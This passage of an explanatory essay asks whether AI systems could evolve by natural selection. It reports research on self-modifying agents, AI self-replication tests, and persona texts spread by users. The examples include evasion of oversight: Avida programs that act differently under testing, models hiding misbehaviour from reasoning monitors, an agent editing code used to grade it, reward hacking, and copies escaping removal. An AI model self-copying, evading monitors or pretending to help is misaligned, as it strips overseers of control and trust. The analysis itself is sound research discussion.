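DeepMind had bred networks with inherited weights several years earlier, in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). Training depends on settings such as the step size, which gradient descent doesn't adjust, and the best setting may change as training goes on. The researchers therefore trained 10 to 80 networks at once with different settings. From time to time, in one version of the method, each network in the bottom fifth received the weights and settings of a network from the top fifth. The program then multiplied each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continued.

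A toy example shows why copying helps. Two networks have two weights each, all starting at 0.9. The score is 1.2 minus the sum of the squared weights, so it peaks at 1.2 when both weights are zero. Each network's settings let training reduce only one weight, the first weight in one network and the second in the other. If they train separately, each ends with one weight still at 0.9 and a score of 0.39. If the weaker network repeatedly copies the stronger one and slightly changes its settings, both weights can reach zero, because each network continues training from weights the other has already reduced.

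On real tasks, Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with training the same number of networks on randomly chosen settings. In a set of three-dimensional video games, the best network's average score was 106 per cent of human performance with the method and 93 per cent with random settings. On four Atari games the method raised the score from 147 to 181 per cent, but in the strategy game StarCraft II only from 36 to 39 per cent. Copying both the weights and the settings worked better than copying either alone. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic results, and adding networks beyond about 40 helped less.

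These networks formed separate lineages, whereas the copies in evolution strategies on language models contribute to one shared set of weights and are then discarded. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the networks' family trees, which show that some of the starting networks had many descendants and others had none. Descendants inherited what their ancestors had learned, which Lo and Zhao consider related to their own model of Lamarckian evolution.

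The population meets the conditions for natural selection, but researchers set the criterion, so this is a case of breeding. Gradient descent made most of the changes to the weights, which fall under inheritance in the Price equation, and selection determined which partly trained networks continued. Selection depended partly on luck, because a network that happened to find a reward early in a game quickly spread through the population, even if its settings were no better than the others'.

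### Agents that rewrite agents

In newer experiments, the population consists of agents that run on language models. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named their system partly after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the researchers tested each change instead.

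The first agent could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent, which studied records of its own failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code, producing a new agent. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined an archive, from which the system never removed anything. Agents with higher scores were more likely to become parents, but, unlike in nature, each child an agent produced reduced its chance of being picked again. This gave neglected lineages a chance to reproduce.

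The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. A smaller gain on the full set is expected, because the highest score on 50 tasks is usually partly due to luck. Only the code around the language models evolved, while the models' weights stayed fixed. The changes included tools that edit a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and uses a model to choose between them.

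Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (selection tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system made hardly any progress without the archive. In the lineage that led to the best agent for SWE-bench, two agents scored lower than their parents, and a system that always built on the current best would have abandoned them. The same thing had happened to the SeRANN lineage that nearly died out. The comparison with the first agent suggests that improved agents are also better at making improvements, though the evidence comes from few runs. A single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

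The evolved code was sometimes useful with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs that the improvements are general, but the second is weak evidence for that.

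Later systems changed the rules for reproduction and variation. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure that produces the changes.

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, evolves agents that do AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a fixed budget to improve pieces of code. The agent could see one score while it worked, but the system graded it on a hidden one. Over eight days the system tried 99 rewrites of the agent and accepted seven, raising the average grade from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or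 beat the engineers' agent on four sets of tasks not used for selection, one of them in weather forecasting. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language models' weights did not change.

AIDE² is less like a population than its predecessor, because every rewrite starts from the best agent so far. In the main run, the engineers' agent wrote all the changes, so the agents didn't rewrite themselves. Srikanth and colleagues tested separately whether an evolved agent would write better changes, with three runs for each agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent, so the test showed no advantage but was too small to rule one out.

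One trait improved without anyone selecting for it. On a separate set of 38 programming tests, the share in which the agent raised its visible score without a matching real benefit fell from 55 to 32 per cent (from about 21 cases to 12). This may be due to an instruction in the final agent's code that warns of hidden scoring, but Srikanth and colleagues didn't establish which rewrites were responsible. Another addition, meant to avoid picking solutions that scored well by luck, never affected a choice. It spread along with useful changes, as the silent mutations did among the SeRANNs.

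The final agent also repaired a scoring program that had been crashing on all of its test cases whenever one failed. The researchers present this as a good sign, since the agent could have exploited the fault instead. But it also means that the agent had changed code used to grade the agents. A breeder who wants to keep control of the selection criterion would have to prevent the agents from changing that code.

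### From experiments to deployed models

The systems differ most in what decided which members reproduced:

| System | What was copied | Source of variation | What decided reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Programs | Random errors | Success at copying and getting resources |
| Computational Life | Programs | Programs rewriting each other, and random errors | Success at copying |
| SeRANN | Instructions for building and training a network | The network's own copying errors | Accuracy on digits, and whether offspring worked |
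| Population-based training | Weights and training settings | Training and random changes to settings | Score on a task |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code | The agent's own rewrites | Score on programming tasks, and number of earlier children |
| AIDE² | An agent's code | Rewrites by another agent | Hidden score on research tasks |

Natural selection can therefore act on neural networks, on the methods used to make them and on the code around them. A network can belong to a Darwinian population even though it is made of weights, and even if it was trained by gradient descent.

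The researchers in these experiments provided a population that kept reproducing, a known link between a trait and the number of copies, and enough generations for the effect to build up. A market may lack these conditions, and none of the experiments measured selection among models that people use.

When variation is random, the number of generations seriously limits evolution. The SeRANNs acquired their first 13 lasting mutations within 270 generations. A company that released two generations of a model a year would need 135 years to reach 270 generations. Directed variation is much faster, with AIDE² making seven accepted changes in eight days, but selection then determines less of the change.

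## Whether AI systems could evolve without people copying them

In nearly every case so far, people or the programs they run have decided which AI systems reproduce. An agent that could copy itself to new computers would weaken that control, and selection might then continue without anyone directing it, as in the ecosystem scenario. But copies would also have to appear faster than people and accidents removed them, and they would have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit and that affect how well they spread. Useful differences would have to keep arising for many generations.

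The geneticist Walter Bodmer (2022), in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, recalls a meeting at which Joshua Lederberg, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. Bodmer thinks this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate themselves completely without human help and keep getting better at it. A program could replicate itself without human help and still not get better at it.

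### The replication threshold

Epidemiologists judge whether a disease can spread by its basic reproductive number, R₀, which *Microbial Primer* defines as the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. The equivalent for software, R, is the average number of copies one copy makes before someone removes it or it stops working.

Suppose R is 0.9, so each system makes 0.9 copies of itself on average. A founder then makes an average of 0.9 copies, those copies make 0.81, and so on. Including the founder, a line averages 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 systems in total. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the same formula for the average size of an outbreak. Some lines last longer than others, but all eventually die out.

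If R is above 1, a line can grow, though it may still die out early through bad luck. Suppose R is 1.5 and the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate. About 22 per cent of copies then leave no copies at all. A line dies out only if the lines of all its founder's copies do, so the probability of extinction, q, must satisfy:

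q = e^(−1.5 × (1 − q))

The chance that a single copy's line dies out is about 42 per cent. Once there are ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is only about 1 in 6,000. Early extinction is more likely if success is less evenly spread, with a few copies leaving many descendants and more leaving none. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the probability that a single founder's line dies out as 1/R, which is 67 per cent here.

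Evolution can rescue a line that would otherwise die out. In 2003, Rustom Antia and colleagues modelled how a disease that spreads poorly among people might adapt before it disappears. Their reasoning also applies to software. Suppose one birth in 1,000 carries a change that raises a line's R from 0.9 to 1.5. Without the change, a founder has nine descendants on average, so the chance that one of them has the change is about 0.9 per cent. The changed line then survives about 58 per cent of the time, so each founder's line has about a 0.5 per cent chance of escaping extinction. With 100 founders, the chance that at least one line escapes is about 40 per cent, and with 1,000 it is more than 99 per cent.

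Lowering R helps even when R is already below 1. At 0.5, a founder has only one descendant on average, and the chance of escape falls to about 0.06 per cent. *Influenza emergence in the face of evolutionary constraints* analyses a similar race between mutation and extinction in flu. Live polio vaccine is a real example. According to *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution*, the vaccine virus is designed to have an R₀ below 1 but can evolve to spread more easily.

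Nobody knows how often a change would lift an AI agent over the threshold, so the figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. R also depends on the surroundings. Measles has an R₀ of 12 to 18, depending on the population, and a security update can lower a program's R from well above 1 to well below it.

### Computer worms as a precedent

A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine over a network, and a computer virus attaches itself to other programs or files. Both show that software can replicate without anyone choosing to copy it. Programmers wrote them to spread, so this ability did not have to evolve first.

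A computer worm doesn't need a history of selection for transmissibility to start with an R above 1, and neither would an AI agent that someone had designed or trained well enough. This weakens one of Boudry's arguments. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI, and Boudry replied that selection had been making the coronavirus's lineage more transmissible for a very long time, whereas AI has always been domesticated. He is right about this history, and Müller and colleagues accept it.

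Computer worms and viruses have shown much less ability to evolve. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami point out in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011) that attackers created over 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 and that, as far as anyone knew, people had engineered all of them. Some programs rewrite their own code as they spread, but this changes only how the code looks. Their behaviour stays the same, so defenders who can recognise it can detect every version equally well.

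Lack of time can't explain why computer viruses haven't evolved complex functions on their own. In one experiment, bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to eat citrate, and Iliopoulos and colleagues estimated that computer viruses could go through that many in a few weeks. They attributed the failure to brittle code, since only a fraction of a per cent of ordinary machine code can change at random without breaking the program. For complex functions to evolve, between 10 and 40 per cent of mutations should ideally be harmless, so that a lineage can accumulate several changes before it reaches a useful combination.

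There were exceptions. A fault in Microsoft Word once randomly corrupted the viruses in its documents, producing thousands of variants. Many could still copy themselves, because copying required only a small part of the code. In other cases, chance damage made a virus unrecognisable to most security software. These cases suggest that changes in appearance alone can produce differences in fitness, which Iliopoulos and colleagues say never happens, because a damaged copy that scanners miss will outlast an undamaged one and pass the damage on. Such viruses were probably a minimal Darwinian population, though they evolved no complex new abilities.

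*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of changes in malware to shrubs and then trees taking over an abandoned field. New kinds of malware replaced old ones as computers changed, malicious programs competed and antivirus software adapted. But programmers supplied the new kinds, so this was succession among human designs.

Brittleness would be less of a problem for AI agents. A language model can rewrite a program so that it still works, as the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did, and Gan and Isola found that many random changes to the weights of a large network do little harm. Boudry accepts Müller and colleagues' argument that incomplete attempts to wipe out self-copying agents would favour the ones hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Defenders would then face opponents that adapt to their defences, a difficulty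 they have so far had mainly with humans.

An AI agent is much harder to hide than a worm, which can be tiny and run on almost any machine. A language model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and it needs powerful processors that somebody is paying for. An agent could copy only its prompts and code and use a model on a company's servers, but then the company could cut it off. The history of worms therefore gives more reason to expect that AI agents would not spread far than that they would change little.

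### What tests of self-copying have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models for the skills that self-copying would require. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, contains 86 tasks in four areas: getting resources such as money and computing power, copying out a model's weights, setting the model up on new computers, and keeping it running there. When it introduced the benchmark in 2025, the institute tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the tasks.

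The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models' success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but it found no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the gains came only in controlled, simplified environments. Models did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

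The UK AI Security Institute's tests are better at ruling out self-replication than at confirming it. If the institute's list of necessary tasks is right, a model that fails one of them probably can't replicate by itself. But the institute does not claim that a model that passes them all could complete the whole process.

Suppose a model must complete four stages to copy itself and has a 60 per cent chance of completing each. If the stages are independent, a whole attempt succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. A copy that makes five attempts before someone removes it then leaves 0.65 copies on average, so its line dies out, while one that makes ten attempts leaves 1.3, so its line can grow. R, the average number of new copies each copy leaves, therefore depends on how long copies survive among people who are trying to remove them, which a simulated environment can't measure well.

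Researchers disagree about how close current systems are to replicating on their own. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues as showing that AI systems have already replicated without being explicitly instructed to, and another from 2026 as showing that they can copy themselves without authorisation. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates Pan and colleagues' study as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously and the RepliBench results as weak evidence that they can't. Neither study showed a system that kept replicating without human help while it had to find resources, evade detection and expand.

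In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that combining the necessary skills over long periods in the real world was "beyond current systems". Both assessments rely largely on tests of models from 2025 or earlier, so they may understate what newer models can do. They are also compatible with what Müller and colleagues say, since a system may be able to make one copy under favourable conditions but not sustain a line of copies under hostile ones.

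### Why a successful copy is not yet evolution

Müller and colleagues say that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Models got the ability from training that made them good at tasks such as programming, not from ancestors that had spread by copying themselves better than their rivals.

Successful self-copying isn't enough to start evolution. If an agent copies its weights, prompts and notes exactly, the copies might do enormous damage, but selection has no more variation to act on than it does among instances of a single commercial model.

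Copies of an AI system could undergo natural selection, in the minimal sense, if they kept notes and passed them on. Suppose one copy learns that a certain kind of computer tends to stay online longer, and records this. Its own copies inherit the note, so they last longer and leave more copies than others do. Complex adaptations would need a long series of such improvements, though agents that change themselves deliberately might need far fewer generations than the self-copying SeRANNs did.

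### Personas that users copied

A replicator can also spread by persuading people to copy it. In 2025, many ChatGPT users began to post texts meant to bring out a particular persona in other people's chatbots. Adele Lopez described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* after looking through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. The personas claimed to be self-aware and wrote mystical texts, often about spirals. Users shared "seeds", short prompts for calling up a similar persona, and "spores", records for preserving a specific one. One user, quoted in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, joked that they were serving as "copy and paste bots".

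*Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator here is the pattern of text and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a persona can be sincerely friendly even if the text that produces it spreads at users' expense.

Two rough figures suggest how hard it would be for such texts to sustain themselves. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked. CivAI estimates that about 30 per cent of cases led to a project of some kind, such as spreading seeds. Even if all these projects had involved seeds, each of these users would have had to get nearly seven other people, on average, to try one to keep the number of personas steady (0.3 × 0.5 × 6.7 is about 1). Personas that appeared without a seed would have added to the total without descending from earlier ones.

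That distinction matters because many of the personas may not have been related. Some users were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts, and Lopez infers that the main themes arose independently in most cases. Lopez also traced nearly all the personas to ChatGPT, and probably to GPT-4o. Activity fell noticeably after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. One model could have produced similar characters for different users without any inheritance. But users did copy some texts. They tested seeds, passed them on and moved personas to other companies' models, so the texts varied and some had descendants.

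Evidence of selection would have to show that some kinds of seed left more descendants because of their content, which neither Lopez nor CivAI measured. One reader of Lopez's post objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that people who believe a persona is a conscious being in trouble may spread its texts out of misguided kindness. This is a fair point about users' motives, but it also suggests a cause for selection. If claims of suffering move people to make copies, texts that make those claims will become more common whether or not the claims are true.

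*Persona Parasitology* predicts that if selection is strong, the texts should split into distinct strains, some suited to long private relationships and others to public posting. If they still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. This test is not decisive, because a text that takes days or weeks to pass between users has had few generations in which to change, users can mix texts freely, and companies replace the models within months.

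Personas can also reach new models through training data, without anyone pasting a prompt. People wrote widely about Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), researchers had 12 models write fairy tales, sometimes with Bing's original instructions and sometimes with only "You are Sydney". In the second case, any information a model has about Sydney's character comes from its training data. This kind of inheritance is slow because it can happen only when a company trains a new model.

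### Texts that agents pass to each other

AI agents can do the copying themselves. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project. One had instructions to promote a cause, such as protecting whales or the supremacy of AI, and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly argued for the cause at the end of the experiment.

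Harmless causes spread among most of the models tested, but harmful ones spread among only some. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. When the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest, the idea usually spread no further. This is a serious weakness for a replicator, because a lineage can't last unless the copies are also good at making copies.

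Papadopoulos and colleagues had evolved the instructions beforehand by having a language model rewrite a pool of candidates over several generations, while their program scored each candidate by how well it spread. People therefore controlled the selection for spreading, and the experiment did not test whether the texts would keep evolving on their own as agents passed them along. Many of the evolved texts used similar language about consciousness, persistence and resonance, whatever cause they promoted, and Lopez's personas used much the same language. Such language may help a text spread, but Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that models may simply associate these themes with the spread of ideas.

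### A checklist for evolvable systems

The risk assessment that Rana and Singh propose looks for five properties, which together make up what they call a functional evolutionary loop:

1. The system can replicate or create new instances autonomously.
2. Changes to its prompts, memories, tools, code or similar parts persist and can pass to later versions.
3. Something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
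4. Something exerts selection pressure, such as rewards, test scores, user engagement, sales or the need to avoid removal.
5. The system has access to an environment, for example through a web browser, a command line, cloud computing or a robot.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has most of these properties to some degree:

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Partly: agents write the code of new agents, but the surrounding program chooses the parents |
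| Lasting, heritable changes | Yes: the code of working agents stays in an archive |
| Variation | Yes: agents rewrite their own code |
| Selection pressure | Yes: mainly scores on programming tasks that the researchers chose |
| Access to an environment | Limited: agents can run commands and edit files |

Yet its agents would stop reproducing as soon as the researchers switched off the program. Rana and Singh's own example is Continual Harness, an agent that revises its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. By their description, it has lasting changes and variation, but it is a single agent that improves rather than a population that competes. Their central question is "Can this system become a lineage?", and Continual Harness would need to produce separate descendants for the answer to be yes.

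Rana and Singh propose that developers record how versions descend from one another and that each variant carry a signature its developer can revoke. They also propose that agents must not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.

The checklist does not measure whether copies outnumber losses. Two agents could have all five properties, but if one leaves 0.5 copies on average and the other 1.5, only the second can sustain itself. Revocable signatures would lower R by making copies easier to remove, if the computers running them check the signatures. Regulators would also have to consider how many people run the agent. A 0.5 per cent chance of escape might seem acceptable for a single experiment, but with 1,000 independent deployments, each with that risk, at least one escape would be almost certain.

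## Which traits selection would favour

A population of AI systems could meet every condition for natural selection and still become more helpful over time, as cattle bred by farmers became more docile. Hendrycks therefore needs a second premise to forecast danger, that selection favours selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it tends to spread the individual's own information, often at the expense of others. In an animal this information is its genes, and in an AI system it could be weights, code or anything else that copies inherit.

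Selfishness in this sense does not require intention. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness without young cubs is more ready to mate. Male lions that cared for all cubs would have fewer of their own, so a gene for this kindness would become rare.

### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law and others telling theirs only to avoid getting caught. The agents mostly behave alike, but when a crime would be profitable and go unnoticed, only those with the looser instruction can commit it. These agents earn more, so other companies adopt them. He expects similar advantages for agents that gain influence, are hard to switch off, or merely seem useful.

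Whether selection favours such traits depends on how other people respond. Suppose breaking the law increases an agent's copies by 5 per cent a year relative to honest agents. If the authorities catch and remove 2 per cent of the lawbreakers each year, lawbreaking still spreads, because 1.05 × 0.98 is about 1.03, but if they remove 6 per cent, it declines, because 1.05 × 0.94 is about 0.99.

The definition of selfishness is also very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, a standard that would also cover the spreadsheets that replaced bookkeepers. Even if a system is selfish in this sense, that is not evidence that it will deceive people or seize power.

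He argues from history that competition has already favoured less safe designs. The chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, and the neural networks that surpassed it are much harder to understand. This example shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the newer systems are more selfish. Boudry cites an analysis by Will Rinehart, who found that newer models score better on tests of alignment, or how well they do what people intend. These tests measure only outward behaviour, so a model could score better without having a better disposition.

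### Kinship, reciprocity and groups

Many animals help one another, and biologists have several explanations for this. Hendrycks argues that none of them gives humans much protection.

A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives often carry it too. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when relatedness × benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of a half, so selection favours helping a sibling if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Hendrycks states the rule backwards, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. If an AI system and a human have a relatedness of zero, no benefit to the human is large enough to outweigh a cost to the AI system. He also expects AI systems to favour one another. But relatedness depends on sharing a particular inherited trait more than competitors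 do on average. Models from rival companies may have no common ancestor, in which case kin selection would not lead them to favour one another over humans.

Reciprocity means helping those who are likely to return the favour. AI systems would have this reason to cooperate with humans as long as humans controlled something they needed, such as electricity, computer chips or repairs. Hendrycks thinks they would have little reason to cooperate once they became far more capable than humans, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. However, people look after bees, which are less intelligent than ravens, because bees provide honey and pollinate crops. AI systems could surpass human intelligence long before or long after they stopped depending on humans for what they need.

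Selection among groups can favour members who cooperate. Hendrycks objects that groups made up only of AI systems would probably outcompete mixed ones, and that cooperative groups are often vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are. At present, though, the competing groups are companies and countries, which contain both people and AI systems. Competition among them could favour AI systems that work well with their own staff, even if they treat a rival's staff badly. This pressure to work well with people would weaken if companies with fewer people consistently did better.

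### What breeders reward

In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry replies that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and who controls them. Companies, regulators and customers mostly want obedient and helpful systems, and he thinks they have made some models irritatingly cautious and flattering.

Breeders can select for tameness. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes, choosing the parents solely by how little fear and aggression they showed towards people. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation were eager for human contact, and 35 per cent in the twentieth.

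Traits bred into domesticated animals can also persist after people lose control of them. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI system would likewise start with whatever dispositions its developers had given it.

The fox breeders wanted tameness above all, but AI developers also want capability. Müller and colleagues see a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, because selecting for intelligence can weaken the breeder's control in a way that breeding cattle for milk does not.

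The strength of this trade-off probably varies from task to task. Following instructions is part of being useful, so customers who choose a better assistant may also choose a more controllable one. But a company that wants an agent to work for weeks without asking permission is selecting for independence. Predicting the effects of selection would require measuring how usefulness and controllability vary together across models, which neither side has done.

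### Why imperfect control selects for evasion

Müller and his co-authors apply their comparison with antibiotics to any imperfect limit on reproduction, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, of which 1,000 are resistant, and each dose of a drug kills 99.99 per cent of the others. Ignoring regrowth, the numbers change as follows:

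| Doses | Sensitive bacteria | Resistant bacteria | Share resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | about 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 2 | about 10 | 1,000 | 99% |

If a drug killed only half of the sensitive bacteria at each dose, resistant bacteria would still be rare after two doses. Selection for evasion is therefore strongest when control is highly effective but not perfect. Even then, selection requires that some members of the population can evade control and pass this ability on.

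*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes how programs in Avida, the simulated world described earlier, evolved a way to evade a test. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, was studying how programs cope with frequent mutations, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. The system measured each new mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent.

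Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the programs the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. He changed the test to use the same range of random inputs as the main environment, but the rates kept rising. Some programs now randomly skipped the tasks that sped up their replication. A program that skipped them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication in the main population and removing any program that replicated faster than its ancestors.

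These programs were far too simple to understand that someone was testing them. They evolved this behaviour because the test deleted mutants that replicated fast under test conditions and spared those that replicated fast only elsewhere. Ofria controlled which mutants survived, so a breeder's control over reproduction doesn't prevent this outcome. A developer who repeatedly discards models that fail a fixed test and builds on those that pass applies a similar pressure. But Avida programs go through many generations quickly, so the case doesn't show how soon commercial models would evolve anything similar.

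Training can produce evasion without selection among models. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers penalised misbehaviour visible in models' written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

### When helping humans pays

In 1863 Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. Lo and Zhao test this idea with a mathematical model, dated November 2026, in which human and AI populations affect each other's growth. Its main assumptions are:

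- An AI lineage consists of instances with the same inherited policy. The policy determines what share of them help humans in each generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment. The rest use all their resources to make more instances.
- Helping costs an instance a fraction *c* of its offspring in a normal generation.
- With probability *p*, a generation suffers a shock, such as a failure in shared software or a power shortage, that affects every instance. Instances then have offspring only if humans restore them or the lineage can restore itself.
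- Humans restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. At *s* = 1 they restore only the helpful ones, and at *s* = 0.5 they don't discriminate.

If humans support helpful and unhelpful AI systems equally, selection favours lineages that give no help at all. This is true even if AI systems depend on humans, and even if help from AI systems makes humanity richer and better able to support those systems, because unhelpful lineages get the same support without giving up anything to help.

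If humans do discriminate, help works like insurance. Suppose shocks come in 5 per cent of generations, helping costs 10 per cent of offspring, and humans restore only helpful instances. A lineage that never helps dies out in the first shock, and one that always helps grows more slowly the rest of the time. Selection favours a lineage in which half the instances help. The general formula, if humans offer restoration but no other reward, is:

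share that help = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

Here *h* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by humans' capacity to restore it. The formula applies when *s* is above 0.5, and a result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 as 1. With *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.10, it gives:

| Accuracy of human targeting (s) | Self-restoration relative to human restoration (h) | Share that help |
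|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 74% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 31% |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0% |

So help can disappear when a lineage is only about half as good at restoring itself as humans are.

Humans can do better by also rewarding helpful instances in normal times. If the reward is a fraction *B* of an instance's normal offspring and (2*s* − 1) × *B* is at least *c*, selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps. With 90 per cent accuracy (*s* = 0.9) and a cost of 10 per cent (*c* = 0.1), a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. This is a good answer to Hendrycks on kinship, because humans can make helping advantageous for an AI system that is not related to them.

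But selection favours systems that benefit people only if people reward those benefits. If people restore the systems they like best, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o under pressure from users, selection favours traits that make a system likeable, which only partly overlap with traits that make it good for people.

### Why helpful behaviour may not last

In the model, help can disappear in several ways even under favourable conditions. A lineage might put resources into restoring itself, and selection switches abruptly from helping humans to self-restoration once the same sacrifice of offspring gives more protection that way. Growth in the AI population can also make help disappear if humans' capacity for restoration stays fixed and has to be spread over more instances.

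People may also stop checking which systems are helpful. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who don't check do better than those who do. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it.

Some help from AI may not be enough for humans to survive, because unhelpful instances do more harm as AI becomes more abundant. In one set of simulations, a growing human population made help more worthwhile while a growing AI population did more harm, so the outcome depended on which happened faster. In 1,000 runs with identical starting conditions, only the timing of shocks differed. Helpfulness took no more than ten human generations to reach the level needed for lasting human population growth in 52 per cent of these runs.

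Direct control can help, but harsher penalties aren't always better. In an example from Lo and Zhao, really helping reduces an instance's offspring by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent, and escaping supervision by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of the instances that neither pretend nor escape. If the penalty for an unhelpful verdict is below about 12 per cent of offspring, selection favours open selfishness. Between about 12 and 56 per cent, it favours real help. Above that, it favours pretence, because helpful instances lose too many offspring to wrongful penalties. With a 90 per cent penalty, helpful instances have about 82 per cent of the normal number of offspring and pretenders have 85 per cent.

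Good behaviour can also fade once control ends. Suppose humans no longer favour helpful instances, helping reduces an instance's offspring by 5 per cent, and 50 AI generations pass in each human generation. After one human generation, a fully helpful lineage would shrink to about 8 per cent of its starting size relative to a selfish one. The friendliness of feral dogs is therefore weak evidence that escaped AI systems would stay tame for long.

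Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities involved are hard to estimate. They also treat people's willingness to check AI systems as an inherited trait, although a government could pay inspectors instead. Selection can also be slow. In three of their examples, the AI population typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to the behaviour selection favoured. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is 12 to 45 human generations, and the conditions would surely have changed by then.

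### How harm affects a parasite

Boudry says that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less lethal, and he finds both reassuring. But selection can either lower or raise virulence, the harm a parasite does to its host, depending on how that harm affects the parasite's spread.

Suppose a mild strain infects 0.2 new hosts a day for ten days, or 2 in total. A more harmful strain infects 0.5 a day for five days, or 2.5 in total, and the most harmful infects 0.6 a day for two and a half days before the host dies, or 1.5 in total. The strain with intermediate virulence therefore spreads best.

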